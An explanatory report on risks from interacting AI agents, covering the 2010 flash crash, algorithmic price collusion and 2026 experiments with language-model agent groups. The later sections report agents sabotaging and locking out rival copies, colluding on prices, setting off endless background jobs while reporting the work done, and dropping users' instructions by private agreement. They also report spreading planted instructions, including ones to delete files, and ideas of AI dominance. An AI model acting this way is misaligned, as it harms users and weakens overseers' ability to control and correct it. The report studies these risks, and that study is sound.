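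In one example, agent A receives a request for a financial report and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to find trends in them. Agent A then combines the results. A network with enough agents of enough kinds, and a good way of passing each task to the right one, might be able to do everything that people can. Standard protocols make such a network easier to build by letting agents from different companies find and use one another's skills.

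The economic argument is that the most advanced model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper specialised agents wherever these are good enough, and a market will grow to connect them. This is close to Drexler's picture of many bounded services, but Tomašev and colleagues focus on the danger that the network acquires general ability without anyone planning it. This could happen gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for distributing tasks, and people might not notice at once.

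One finding that would count against the hypothesis is that single models improve so quickly that one becomes an AGI before any network does. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models failed at software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, but that is now out of date. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). This progress weakens the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because a group of stronger models might improve just as fast.

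The economics could also favour general models. Suppose a general model does a job for 10 pence and a specialised agent does it for 6. If finding the specialist, explaining the task and checking the result cost another 5 pence, the general model is cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues accept that high costs of this kind would keep the network sparse and delay the patchwork.

The proposed sign of a patchwork AGI is that it routinely solves tasks, across many fields, that no member can solve alone. The most useful evidence would come from comparing the network with a single agent that has the same tools and computing power. If the single agent did as well, the network would have added convenience and perhaps speed, but no new ability. The financial report may well fail this test, because a general-purpose agent that can search, read documents and run code does not need three other agents to produce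 it. The example shows that a company can divide tools among agents, but not that a group can become more intelligent than its members.

The hypothesis is hard to refute outright because it has no deadline and it allows for a patchwork that might emerge gradually, with no clear moment of arrival. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes a related claim that is easier to test. It argues that today's models lack coordination, meaning added checks, memory and oversight, and that more scale will not make up for this. On a benchmark of causal reasoning, leading models score at least 96 per cent on questions about observations but only 20 to 75 per cent on counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened otherwise. A single model that narrowed this gap to within 10 points through scale or further training alone would refute the claim. A comparable test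 for the patchwork hypothesis would specify a set of tasks, a date and the margin by which groups should beat the best single agent.

Tomašev and colleagues also argue that a group of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI. Nobody can easily read what goes on inside one large model, but agents in a group have to send messages and make payments, which people can record, tax, slow down or block. This is a serious point against the claim that interaction raises the risk, but it assumes that somebody has built a market with such controls and that the agents have to use it. Their main worry is a patchwork that forms spontaneously among agents from many owners, where the controls would be missing unless someone had put them in place beforehand.

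### Why testing agents one at a time does not certify the group

A company with 100 agents can test each one individually in 100 tests. But the agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. If each test takes an hour and the company runs one at a time, testing every pair would take almost seven months, and testing every group of three would take more than 18 years. There are about 10³⁰ possible groups of all sizes.

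Testing is somewhat easier than these numbers imply. A company can run many tests at once, and it can skip most of them if many of the agents are copies, since 100 agents of five kinds form only 15 kinds of pair. A deeper problem is that small groups may not behave like large ones. The booking assistants hold back in pairs but overbook in groups of ten, and an error that dies out when each agent has ten contacts can spread widely when each has forty.

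Some guarantees carry over from individual agents to the group. If no agent can spend more than £10 a day, 100 agents cannot spend more than £1,000. If none of them can reach the internet, the group can't either. These are limits on what an agent can do, whatever it decides. But a rule that no agent may both read records and send email doesn't stop one agent from reading records and passing them to another that sends email. A good test result also doesn't carry over if it depends on how the agent behaved with the particular agents around it during the test.

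Agents from different companies are harder still to test together. In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues noted that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test their agents against one another's, and proposed neutral, secure environments for doing so. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded the essay and published the report by Hammond and colleagues, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

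More recent guidance does recommend group tests. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The sixth, "Multi-Agent Stability", means that a system can withstand failures that come from interaction, such as feedback loops and errors that cascade from agent to agent.

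The principle divides the work between developers, who build agents, and deployers, who put them to use. Developers should set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share information. They should also anticipate how errors could spread, accumulate over time or affect several agents through a shared component. Deployers should follow the developers' rules and test for behaviour that appears only when agents interact, even if each agent has already been judged safe. Developers and deployers should work together on safety controls for the whole system and on tests across deployments that share a model, a tool or infrastructure.

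Some companies already apply limits of this kind. According to Casper and Mindermann, Anthropic restricts how many agents can run at once in a session and how many times a task can be passed from one agent to another. Such caps may work by limiting how far errors spread. At p = 0.2, letting each agent message only four others reduces the new cases per old case from 2 to 0.8, which brings the expected total to 5.

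The guidance is voluntary, and its section on stability does not specify how large a test group should be or what result counts as a pass. A company could test three agents together for an afternoon and claim to have followed the advice. Casper and Mindermann describe the principle as one of the newest in the field and list governing multi-agent systems as an open problem.

### Are these just ordinary engineering problems?

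An engineer might object that none of this is special to AI. Power companies have long dealt with cascading grid failures, computer worms are decades old, and automated trading had its flash crash in 2010. Engineers have also developed remedies. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, summarises the report by Hammond and colleagues and mentions limits on the number of agents in a network, updates that do not reach every agent at once, and switches that disconnect agents in an emergency. The aim is for systems to "fail gracefully and gradually".

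The objection is right about much of the list, and separating reliability from control shows how much. An unreliable system does the wrong thing, but people may still be able to stop it and correct the problem. They lose control only if they can no longer reliably do that. Each of the four mechanisms can cause either problem.

| Mechanism | A problem of reliability | A problem of control |
|---|---|---|
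| Conflicting incentives | Assistants overbook restaurants until the restaurants charge a deposit | Nobody has authority over all the agents, and any owner who withdraws one loses by it |
| Spread | A wrong figure gets into many reports, and staff correct them | Agents act on a harmful instruction and pass it on faster than staff can disconnect them |
| Correlated failure | Every rota fails on the same morning, and managers draw them up by hand | The program that should detect the fault or shut the agents down fails for the same reason |
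| Combined capability | Agents that should produce a report together produce a bad one | The group can do something that the limits on its members were meant to prevent |

Reliability problems can still be very serious. SIPRI describes a laboratory where several agents run an experiment with dangerous pathogens and misunderstand one another about safety procedures, so the pathogens escape. People could switch off every agent and still face an epidemic. This kind of accident calls for better engineering and perhaps a ban on such uses, but people have not lost control of the agents.

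The institute's other scenario comes closer to a loss of control. Two states use agents to attack and defend computer networks, and the agents learn that aggression works. Either state can shut down its own agents at any time, but neither may dare to, because that would leave it exposed to the other state's agents.

Agents also differ from the parts of a power grid in that they may look for ways around safeguards, which the engineer's objection overlooks. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold that would trigger a halt, so they propose thresholds that change and that the agents cannot see. Ordinary safety engineering assumes that nothing is deliberately evading the safeguards. Computer security does not make that assumption, so the engineer could reply that it already has the right tools. But the opponent in computer security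 is usually an outsider, whereas here it could be the company's own agents.

The companion report to the Singapore Consensus has a similar gap. Casper and Mindermann say its measures deal with agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. The measures do not cover agents that work exactly as built and effectively pursue a misaligned goal, the case that matters most for a sudden loss of control.

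Bengio's three conditions for losing control are a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Combined capability can supply the last two, but it is less clear that interaction can also supply the misaligned goal. Hammond and colleagues imagine a group of moderation programs on a social network, each set to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts, that together push users' political views in one direction. An observer might best predict the group's behaviour by treating that shift as its goal, although nobody chose it and no single program pursues it. When they published their report in 2025, the year before the attack on Hugging Face, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had developed collective agency.

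## What has happened when specialised trading and pricing programs interacted?

Programs that trade futures or set petrol prices help to test whether interactions between specialised systems can cause harm. On 6 May 2010, trading programs in the United States took part in an unplanned crash that lasted minutes. After 2017, pricing software seems to have raised profit margins at German petrol stations, but only where stations had competitors.

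### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth roughly $50,000 at the time. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon's events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

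Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2.30 p.m., according to the CFTC and SEC staffs, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2.32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it held. It used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went through.

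High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold anything for long, were among the likely first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, from 2.41, sold about 2,000 of them. They also traded heavily in both directions, which raised the volume and so made the fund's program sell faster. The program's rule worked only if high volume meant plenty of buyers, which was not the case that afternoon.

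Such a loop can speed up on its own if each sale triggers enough further trading. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to v trades within a minute, counting the sale itself and every resale. In the next minute, the program sells 0.09 × v more contracts for each one it sold before. If v is 5, each sale leads to only 0.45 further sales, so the effect dies out. If v exceeds about 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the program speeds up without any new decision by its owner. Errors that pass between agents have the same kind of threshold.

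In the 14 seconds from 2.45.13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, almost half the total volume, but their holdings rose by only about 200 contracts. The regulators' staffs call this a "hot potato" effect. The E-mini had fallen about 3 per cent in the previous four minutes, and fell another 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds. Waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

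At 2.45.28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then set a new opening price by auction. Prices steadied, and according to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the E-mini rose by more than 40 points, or nearly 4 per cent, in the next three minutes.

The fund's program kept selling until about 2.51. After the pause it sold some 40,000 contracts, at more than twice its earlier average rate, while prices were rising, so heavy selling alone can't explain the fall. The pause had given buyers time to return, and with enough of them the same program did no visible damage.

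The way the fund sold also mattered. It had sold at least as many contracts in a day once in the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. On that occasion, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

### Pauses that helped and pauses that hurt

The share market had its own crisis at about 2.45. Many firms' trading programs stopped automatically because prices had moved too far, so that staff could check the data for errors and assess how much risk the firm was carrying. Some firms then offered to buy and sell fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely.

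Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Sell orders then traded against placeholder quotes, which firms post far from the market price only to meet a duty to quote at all times. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The CFTC and SEC staffs counted over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40 p.m. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and after the market closed the exchanges and the industry's regulator agreed to cancel all of those trades.

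The futures exchange's pause, by contrast, stopped everyone at once, so no trader could sell into a market that the buyers had left. This was possible because the E-mini trades on only one exchange. After the crash, the SEC announced similar pauses for every share in the S&P 500, according to the *New York Times*. These circuit breakers halt trading when the price moves too sharply. A company that gives each of its agents an emergency stop should therefore also ask what the remaining agents will do when half of them stop.

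### Did the high-frequency traders cause the crash?

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which made up about a third of trading volume on the earlier days. Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

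The researchers then compared, second by second, how these traders' holdings moved with the price. The relationship did not change significantly while the market fell, but it did change for slower traders who also bought and sold all day. The fast programs thus seem to have behaved during the crash much as they did on a normal day, when a tester watching them would have seen nothing alarming.

High-frequency traders' ordinary behaviour could still make a fall steeper, because they often took the last buy orders at a given price. On the three earlier days, they accounted for about 34 per cent of the selling that used up waiting buy orders, but 55 per cent of the selling that took the last of those orders before the price dropped a step. The pattern on 6 May was similar.

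Many accounts overstate how certain it is that they made the crash worse. A 2011 version of the paper concludes that they did not trigger the crash but worsened it by how they responded to the selling. The 2014 version similarly says that they contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The final article is more cautious, and notes that prices and holdings influence each other, so its comparison cannot establish cause. It also does not independently confirm the official report, which drew partly on an early version of the same research.

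An economist could also object that this type of crash can happen without computers. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which a sudden rush of sell orders overwhelms the traders who normally buy, and prices collapse without any bad news. Some of the fall might have happened with human traders. The programs made it faster, and the fund's volume rule created a loop in which trading led to more selling.

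People lost control of the market for about four and a half minutes in futures and up to 20 minutes in some shares, when nobody could reliably direct or limit the programs' effect on prices. Firms still had control of their own programs and could switch them off, as many did. The last and steepest part of the fall in futures took 15 seconds, which left people little time to act, and an automatic safeguard stopped it. Recovery in the share market depended more on staff who checked their systems and resumed trading.

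### How pricing programs learned to keep prices high

The trading programs followed fixed rules, but many newer pricing programs learn from experience, so they can arrive at a strategy that nobody wrote. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two such programs would learn to avoid competing.

In their simulation, two firms sell similar products, and each uses a program that picks one of 15 prices in every period. The programs cannot exchange messages, and nobody tells them how the market works or asks them to cooperate. Each remembers only the two prices of the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every situation and every price, the program keeps an estimate Q of the profit it can expect in the long run, so its whole knowledge is a table of 3,375 numbers. After each period it updates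 one of them:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + δ × best Q in the next situation).

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ, which is below 1, sets how much weight it gives to future profit. With an old estimate of 100, a bracket equal to 80 and an α of 0.15, the new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 80 = 97. The program picks prices at random at first, but over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. This method is called Q-learning.

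Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N the profit under normal competition and π_M the profit if the two firms acted as a monopoly. If competition yields £100 and monopoly £200, a gain of 0.85 means a profit of £185. Across a wide range of learning settings, the average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. Prices almost always ended up above the competitive level, though rarely as high as a monopolist's.

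High prices alone don't prove collusion, because two badly trained programs might have failed to find the best price. So the researchers took trained pairs and forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. In one typical case, the other program cut its price by about 13 per cent, from 1.78 to 1.54. Economists call such a response a punishment, and it explains why neither program gains by competing. The forced price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. A price cut brings in more profit now but leads to a situation in which the table's estimates are lower.

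The controls support this reading. When the researchers gave future profits much less weight in the programs, the gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent, of which up to 12 points could come from rounding to the 15 available prices. Programs with no memory, which cannot respond to a rival's price cut, also made only modest gains. Adding firms reduced the gain to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

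### Long training and a familiar rival

The main weakness of the simulation is how long the programs take to train. With middling settings, a pair of programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That would be about 19 months if they changed prices once a minute, and more than 2,300 years if they changed them once a day. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle.

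A firm could train its program in a simulation before using it, but the program's cooperation depends on which rival it faces. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the gain dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. It recovered to a somewhat lower level than before in less than a tenth of the original training time. When one firm instead entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60 per cent, and undercutting paid off in a sizeable share of cases.

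The two programs were also of the same type, which may make coordination easier. The researchers added most complications one at a time, whereas a real market has many at once. The experiment shows that simple programs can learn to collude without being instructed to, but it is a poor guide to how often they would. It also does not show how long learning to collude would take other kinds of program, such as agents built on language models, which are extensively trained before they set any prices.

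### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but there was no record of which stations had adopted it, so the researchers searched each station's prices for sudden changes in patterns typical of such software. Most of the changes they found happened around 2017.

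Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, they may have better managers, who might have raised margins anyway. To address this, the researchers used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. This method works only if the headquarters' decision affects a station's margin solely through the software.

Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations that had competitors, according to the 2021 version of the study. In their 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that in places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one station adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent if both did. A station with a margin of 10 cents a litre would then make 12.8 cents.

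These comparisons are close to the single-agent baseline needed to test for interaction. If the software had raised margins only by better judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should also have gained, as should stations that adopted it when their only rival did not. The pattern is consistent with programs affecting each other. However, stations without competitors may not be a perfect control, because they have no competition for the software to weaken.

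The study also could not observe the programs, so it cannot confirm that they punish price cuts as the simulated ones did. The same margins may have another cause. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss the possibility that a software supplier acts as a hub through which its customers coordinate. In that case the harm would come from the shared supplier rather than from anything the programs learned about each other. Clark and Ershov, who also worked on the larger study, conclude only that the software "may have softened competition".

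### Why high prices can outlast a crash

The station owners never lost control of their own software, and could presumably override a price or go back to setting prices by hand. But they had little reason to, because they kept the higher margins, which drivers paid for. By McKee's definition, control requires someone who can stop the system and who stands to lose by failing to act. In the flash crash, the futures exchange could stop trading and had good reason to, whereas the station owners could stop their programs but profited from leaving them running.

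Competition authorities are the obvious bodies to step in instead, but the law mostly targets explicit agreements, and the simulated programs made none. Calvano and colleagues suggest that an authority could demand a suspected program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which is impossible with a human manager. Without intervention, the higher prices could last for years. Drivers would be worse off for longer than investors were in 2010, although this is more a failure of competition than a loss of control over AI.

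None of these programs tried to avoid correction. The fund's program had a rule about trading volume, and the pricing programs each had a table of 3,375 profit estimates, but neither design took account of people who might intervene. Correcting only one program may still not be enough. In the simulation, the researchers forced one program to charge less, and within a few periods both prices had climbed back. An authority that ordered a single station to cut its price for a day might see the same result. It would have to change the programs at both stations or forbid them to respond to each other's prices. The specialised programs in these cases caused unintended harm by interacting, but they did not prevent people from making such changes.

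## What do experiments with groups of language-model agents show?

The programs that traded futures and set petrol prices could not message one another. Agents built on language models can exchange messages, run software and edit files, so a group of them can go wrong in more ways but can also fix more of its own problems. In 2026, researchers tested such groups in mock companies, markets and chat servers, and most found some harm. Few also ran a single-agent baseline, which is needed to tell how much of the harm came from interaction.

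### Teams and single agents on the same business tasks

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. The same model did 12 tasks both alone and as a team of agents. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.1, made by Anthropic, where most of the authors work.

In ten of the tasks, a client asks a consultancy for a plan, for example to raise the profits of a regional bank. Each is based on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company, so each has a tempting plan that would hurt people. The team's agents have roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern, and they email one another until one of them writes the proposal. The other two tasks involve writing software. One program has to recommend news articles that attract as many views as possible,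 from a collection in which false stories tend to attract more views than true ones. The other decides which patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as sending them home.

An AI judge scored the consultancy's proposals for business value and for how well they followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. On average, teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics.

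On the judge's seven-point ethics scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters also judged 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. They also rated single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 against 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1, although their ratings correlated only moderately with the judge's.

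The transcripts suggest two explanations. The first is that a manager agent divides up the work, so the agent that prepares the financial projections never considers whom the plan might harm. A lone agent has to deal with the whole problem, and in these runs it always reasoned about the ethics. The second is that objections had little effect. When an agent raised an ethical concern by email, the others tended to ignore it and then stopped writing to that agent. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself but approved this one without comment.

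Shen and colleagues found that adding reviewers alone did not close the gap. Across a sample of 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and different chains of command, structure made little difference to the scores. The agents' instructions mattered more, since teams scored lower on ethics when more of their members were told to ignore it.

In the software tasks, the researchers allowed the lone agent more iterations because it had more work to do, but it may still have done less computing than the team.

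### A newer model nearly closes the gap on two tasks out of three

The researchers then repeated the tests with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. A newer model could improve the results in two ways. It might make single agents and teams better by the same amount, or it might help teams in particular. To tell these apart, they fitted the equation

score = constant + a × T + b × N + c × T × N,

where T is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and N is 1 for the newer model and 0 for the older one. The difference between a team and a single agent is then a for the older model and a + c for the newer one. For the consultancy's ethics scores, a was −0.483 and c was +0.438, so the newer model's difference was only −0.045.

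| Setting | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

Scores range from 0 to 1, and a negative number means that teams scored lower than single agents. With the newer model, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21 in the news task, so the gap between them stayed the same. In the other two settings, the gap in ethics almost disappeared, but teams also lost most of their business advantage, which fell from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy.

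Among the other models, the gap was large for Claude Sonnet 4, but OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send the emails in the right format, so its teams achieved little.

The study therefore supports the claim that a group may behave worse than its members do alone, but only for some models and tasks. It also measures behaviour much less serious than a loss of control, since a client can read a harmful proposal and reject it. However, an owner who trusts the team because its model passed every test may not check the proposal closely.

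### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which the agents had conflicting goals, unlike Shen's teams, which worked towards a common one. In each run, the company told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies initially knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

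With every model tested, the copies soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They shut down rivals' programs, took away rivals' access to the machine and disguised their own programs. Their instructions did not mention rivals or call for any of this.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the conflict did not end. In many of the truces, agents removed their harmful code, apologised in writing and asked for a person to step in. But in some runs, the more capable Mythos agents locked out their rivals and only later restored their access. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily better at coordinating and may turn to force sooner.

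In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers then gave up their users' instructions. This was a sensible way to end the fight, but the users should have made that decision, and two out of three would not have got what they had asked for. This may matter as much for human control as the sabotage, because people might notice a crashed program sooner than a polite agreement among agents to drop users' instructions.

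The company reports no single-agent baseline for this experiment. Simply running one agent alone would prove little, since it would have no rivals to sabotage. A better test would give one agent the same task while an ordinary script, or a person, kept undoing its work. If the agent reacted just as forcefully, the cause would be how the model deals with obstacles, and the other AI agents in the original experiment would have contributed only the obstacle.

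### Larger groups with a shared forum

In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They had a forum for sharing findings and reviewing one another's work. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws and produced about 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Separate agents running on the same model, each assigned a part of the code to search, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

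That is about ten flaws per million tokens for the group and three for the separate agents. However, the group could search anywhere, and about half the flaws it found were outside the core code to which the separate agents were directed. Within the core code, the group found about five per million tokens, which the company regards as comparable to the separate agents' rate. Some of the apparent benefit of interaction may therefore have come from the group's freedom to choose where to search.

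Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. This causes trouble when resources are scarce. Agents that shared a system with limited capacity each kept asking whether their job could run, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The group brought the system close to a standstill, whereas one agent with this habit would have been a nuisance at most.

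### Collusion over prices

Calvano and colleagues' simple pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn to keep prices high. Agents built on language models can start much sooner because the models have been trained on a great deal of text about business. Anthropic put three to eight of these agents in a simulated market, each with the same costs and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

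The company reports that the agents also colluded without any direct way to communicate, by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public list. The evidence for this second finding is weaker, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they were competing hard. How far the prices stayed above cost matters more, and the company does not give that figure. It also does not report forcing one agent to undercut the others to see whether they would punish it, which was the most convincing part of the earlier study.

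### Misplaced trust

Agents in a group depend on what others tell them. In an Anthropic test of this dependence, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which road to take, using reports from four sources. One source sometimes gave false reports, which the agent could detect by comparing them with the others. As the false reports became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. The sources were scripts, not other agents, so the experiment tested only one agent's judgement.

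A second experiment compared groups with a single agent. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which of two people to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and together these pointed to the right one. In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

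The groups did worse than chance because the agents settled on what they all already knew. People make the same mistake in similar experiments. The comparison shows that splitting information among agents led to worse choices, but it does not show that talking made them worse, since an agent with only its own share of the facts would probably have chosen wrongly too.

The problems in the two experiments need opposite remedies. An agent that trusts others less will be harder to deceive but more likely to dismiss the only agent that has the decisive fact. People use reputations, courts and peer review to make trust depend on who is speaking and why, but agents have little of that kind to rely on yet.

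### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) took a looser approach than the experiments so far, which were each designed around one question. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI assistants, and connected them to email, file storage and the chat platform Discord. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and all six could rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

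A researcher asked two agents to keep replying to each other's messages. In a revised web version of their paper, which links to the chat logs, Shapira and colleagues say that the exchange lasted about an hour before the agents ended it themselves. In the first version, they said that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The correction matters because the nine-day figure suggests that the exchange would have continued until a person stopped it. However, when asked for something brief, the agents also set up background programs with no end point and then reported that the job was done.

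Only four of the eleven main cases involve one agent affecting another, and a person set off all four. The first is the loop. In the second, which was a success, one agent taught another how to download research papers. In the third, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a rulebook that the researcher could secretly edit, and the agent passed it on to other agents without being asked. In the fourth, a researcher posed as an agent's owner and got it to spread a false accusation to its contacts.

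The other seven cases needed no second agent. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. In another case, a researcher changed his display name to the owner's and opened a new private chat, and the agent accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory files at his request. These failures support the objection that a single agent with wide access is dangerous enough.

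One exchange between agents arose without a researcher prompting it, and it made them more careful. After a routine reminder to check their email, two agents posted summaries of their recent work. One noticed that the same researcher had asked both of them to move files, and warned the other that this looked like an attempt to trick them. The second agent agreed to refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this decision in the second agent's memory files, so the agent might not have kept to it.

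Agents that support each other can also reinforce a mistake. When a researcher claimed that someone had stolen the owner's accounts, two agents rejected the story and congratulated each other on spotting a trick. They had checked it by messaging the supposedly stolen Discord account to ask whether the owner still controlled it. The agents happened to be right, but their check was unreliable because a thief would have given the same answer.

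The study has no single-agent baseline and gives no failure rates, because its aim was to find out which failures were possible. The agents' set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is that the system is not meant for use by several people and strangers should have no direct access to it.

### How ideas and bad behaviour spread

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) separates three questions about misbehaviour in a group: how it starts, how it spreads and whether other agents correct it. Most research on contagion covers only how it spreads, since researchers cause the first case themselves. The paper also sets a low threshold for a "rogue state", which an agent enters as soon as it proposes a prohibited action, even if people can easily stop it.

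In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. Six agents shared a programming job, and the researchers gave one of them an idea to spread by message. Some ideas were fairly harmless, such as devotion to whales, while others were plainly harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate people. To make the ideas more contagious, the researchers had another model rewrite them over several generations and kept the versions that spread best. An agent counted as infected only if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the idea.

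The harmless ideas spread more easily than the harmful ones. Agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 took up the idea of AI dominance, while those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Gemini agents that took it up often left their work and wrote programs to preserve the idea, and they quite commonly discussed how to convert or remove the agents that had not joined them. Seriously harmful actions were rare. The ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest.

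In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their memory of the conversation afterwards, so anything planted could survive only in their files. This time some of the planted messages called for an action, ranging from posting an advertisement to deleting a user's files. In these tests, 88 per cent of infected agents had copied the message into the file that holds their basic instructions, and they passed it on in 55 per cent of meetings. The other 12 per cent had saved it elsewhere and passed it on in only 17 per cent. The average is

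0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50,

so an outbreak would grow if each infected agent met more than two uninfected ones. The difference between the two kinds of file is important for the wider claim. The messages spread well mainly because agents could rewrite their own instructions, so interaction and self-modification together did far more than interaction alone would have done.

The messages also changed as agents reworded them and passed them on. After several meetings, a demand for AI rights might be reduced to a vague request to remember other agents. The versions that kept their meaning included an instruction for each agent to copy the text exactly.

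Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", mainly because it is easy to reduce. Adding a paragraph to an agent's instructions that warned about self-spreading ideas protected it almost completely, even against messages the researchers had developed to overcome the warning. In many cases, a warned agent persuaded the infected agent to clean up its instructions. The messages also failed to spread by themselves on an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where unrelated posts diluted them and agents trusted strangers less.

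These defences work only if someone thinks to include the warning. Choosing a stronger model is a less reliable protection. GPT-5.4 resisted the idea of AI dominance, but it was about as likely as the smaller Haiku 4.5 to pass on instructions for harmful or unwanted actions.

Other studies suggest that bad behaviour may be harder to correct when nobody has written it into a message. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), three agents repeatedly played games in which each could gain at the others' expense. Agents with default settings became more antisocial as they played. Repeating their original instructions often made this shift worse, but reinforcing the model's existing traits reduced it. A warning about a particular danger may therefore work even when a general reminder to behave well does not.

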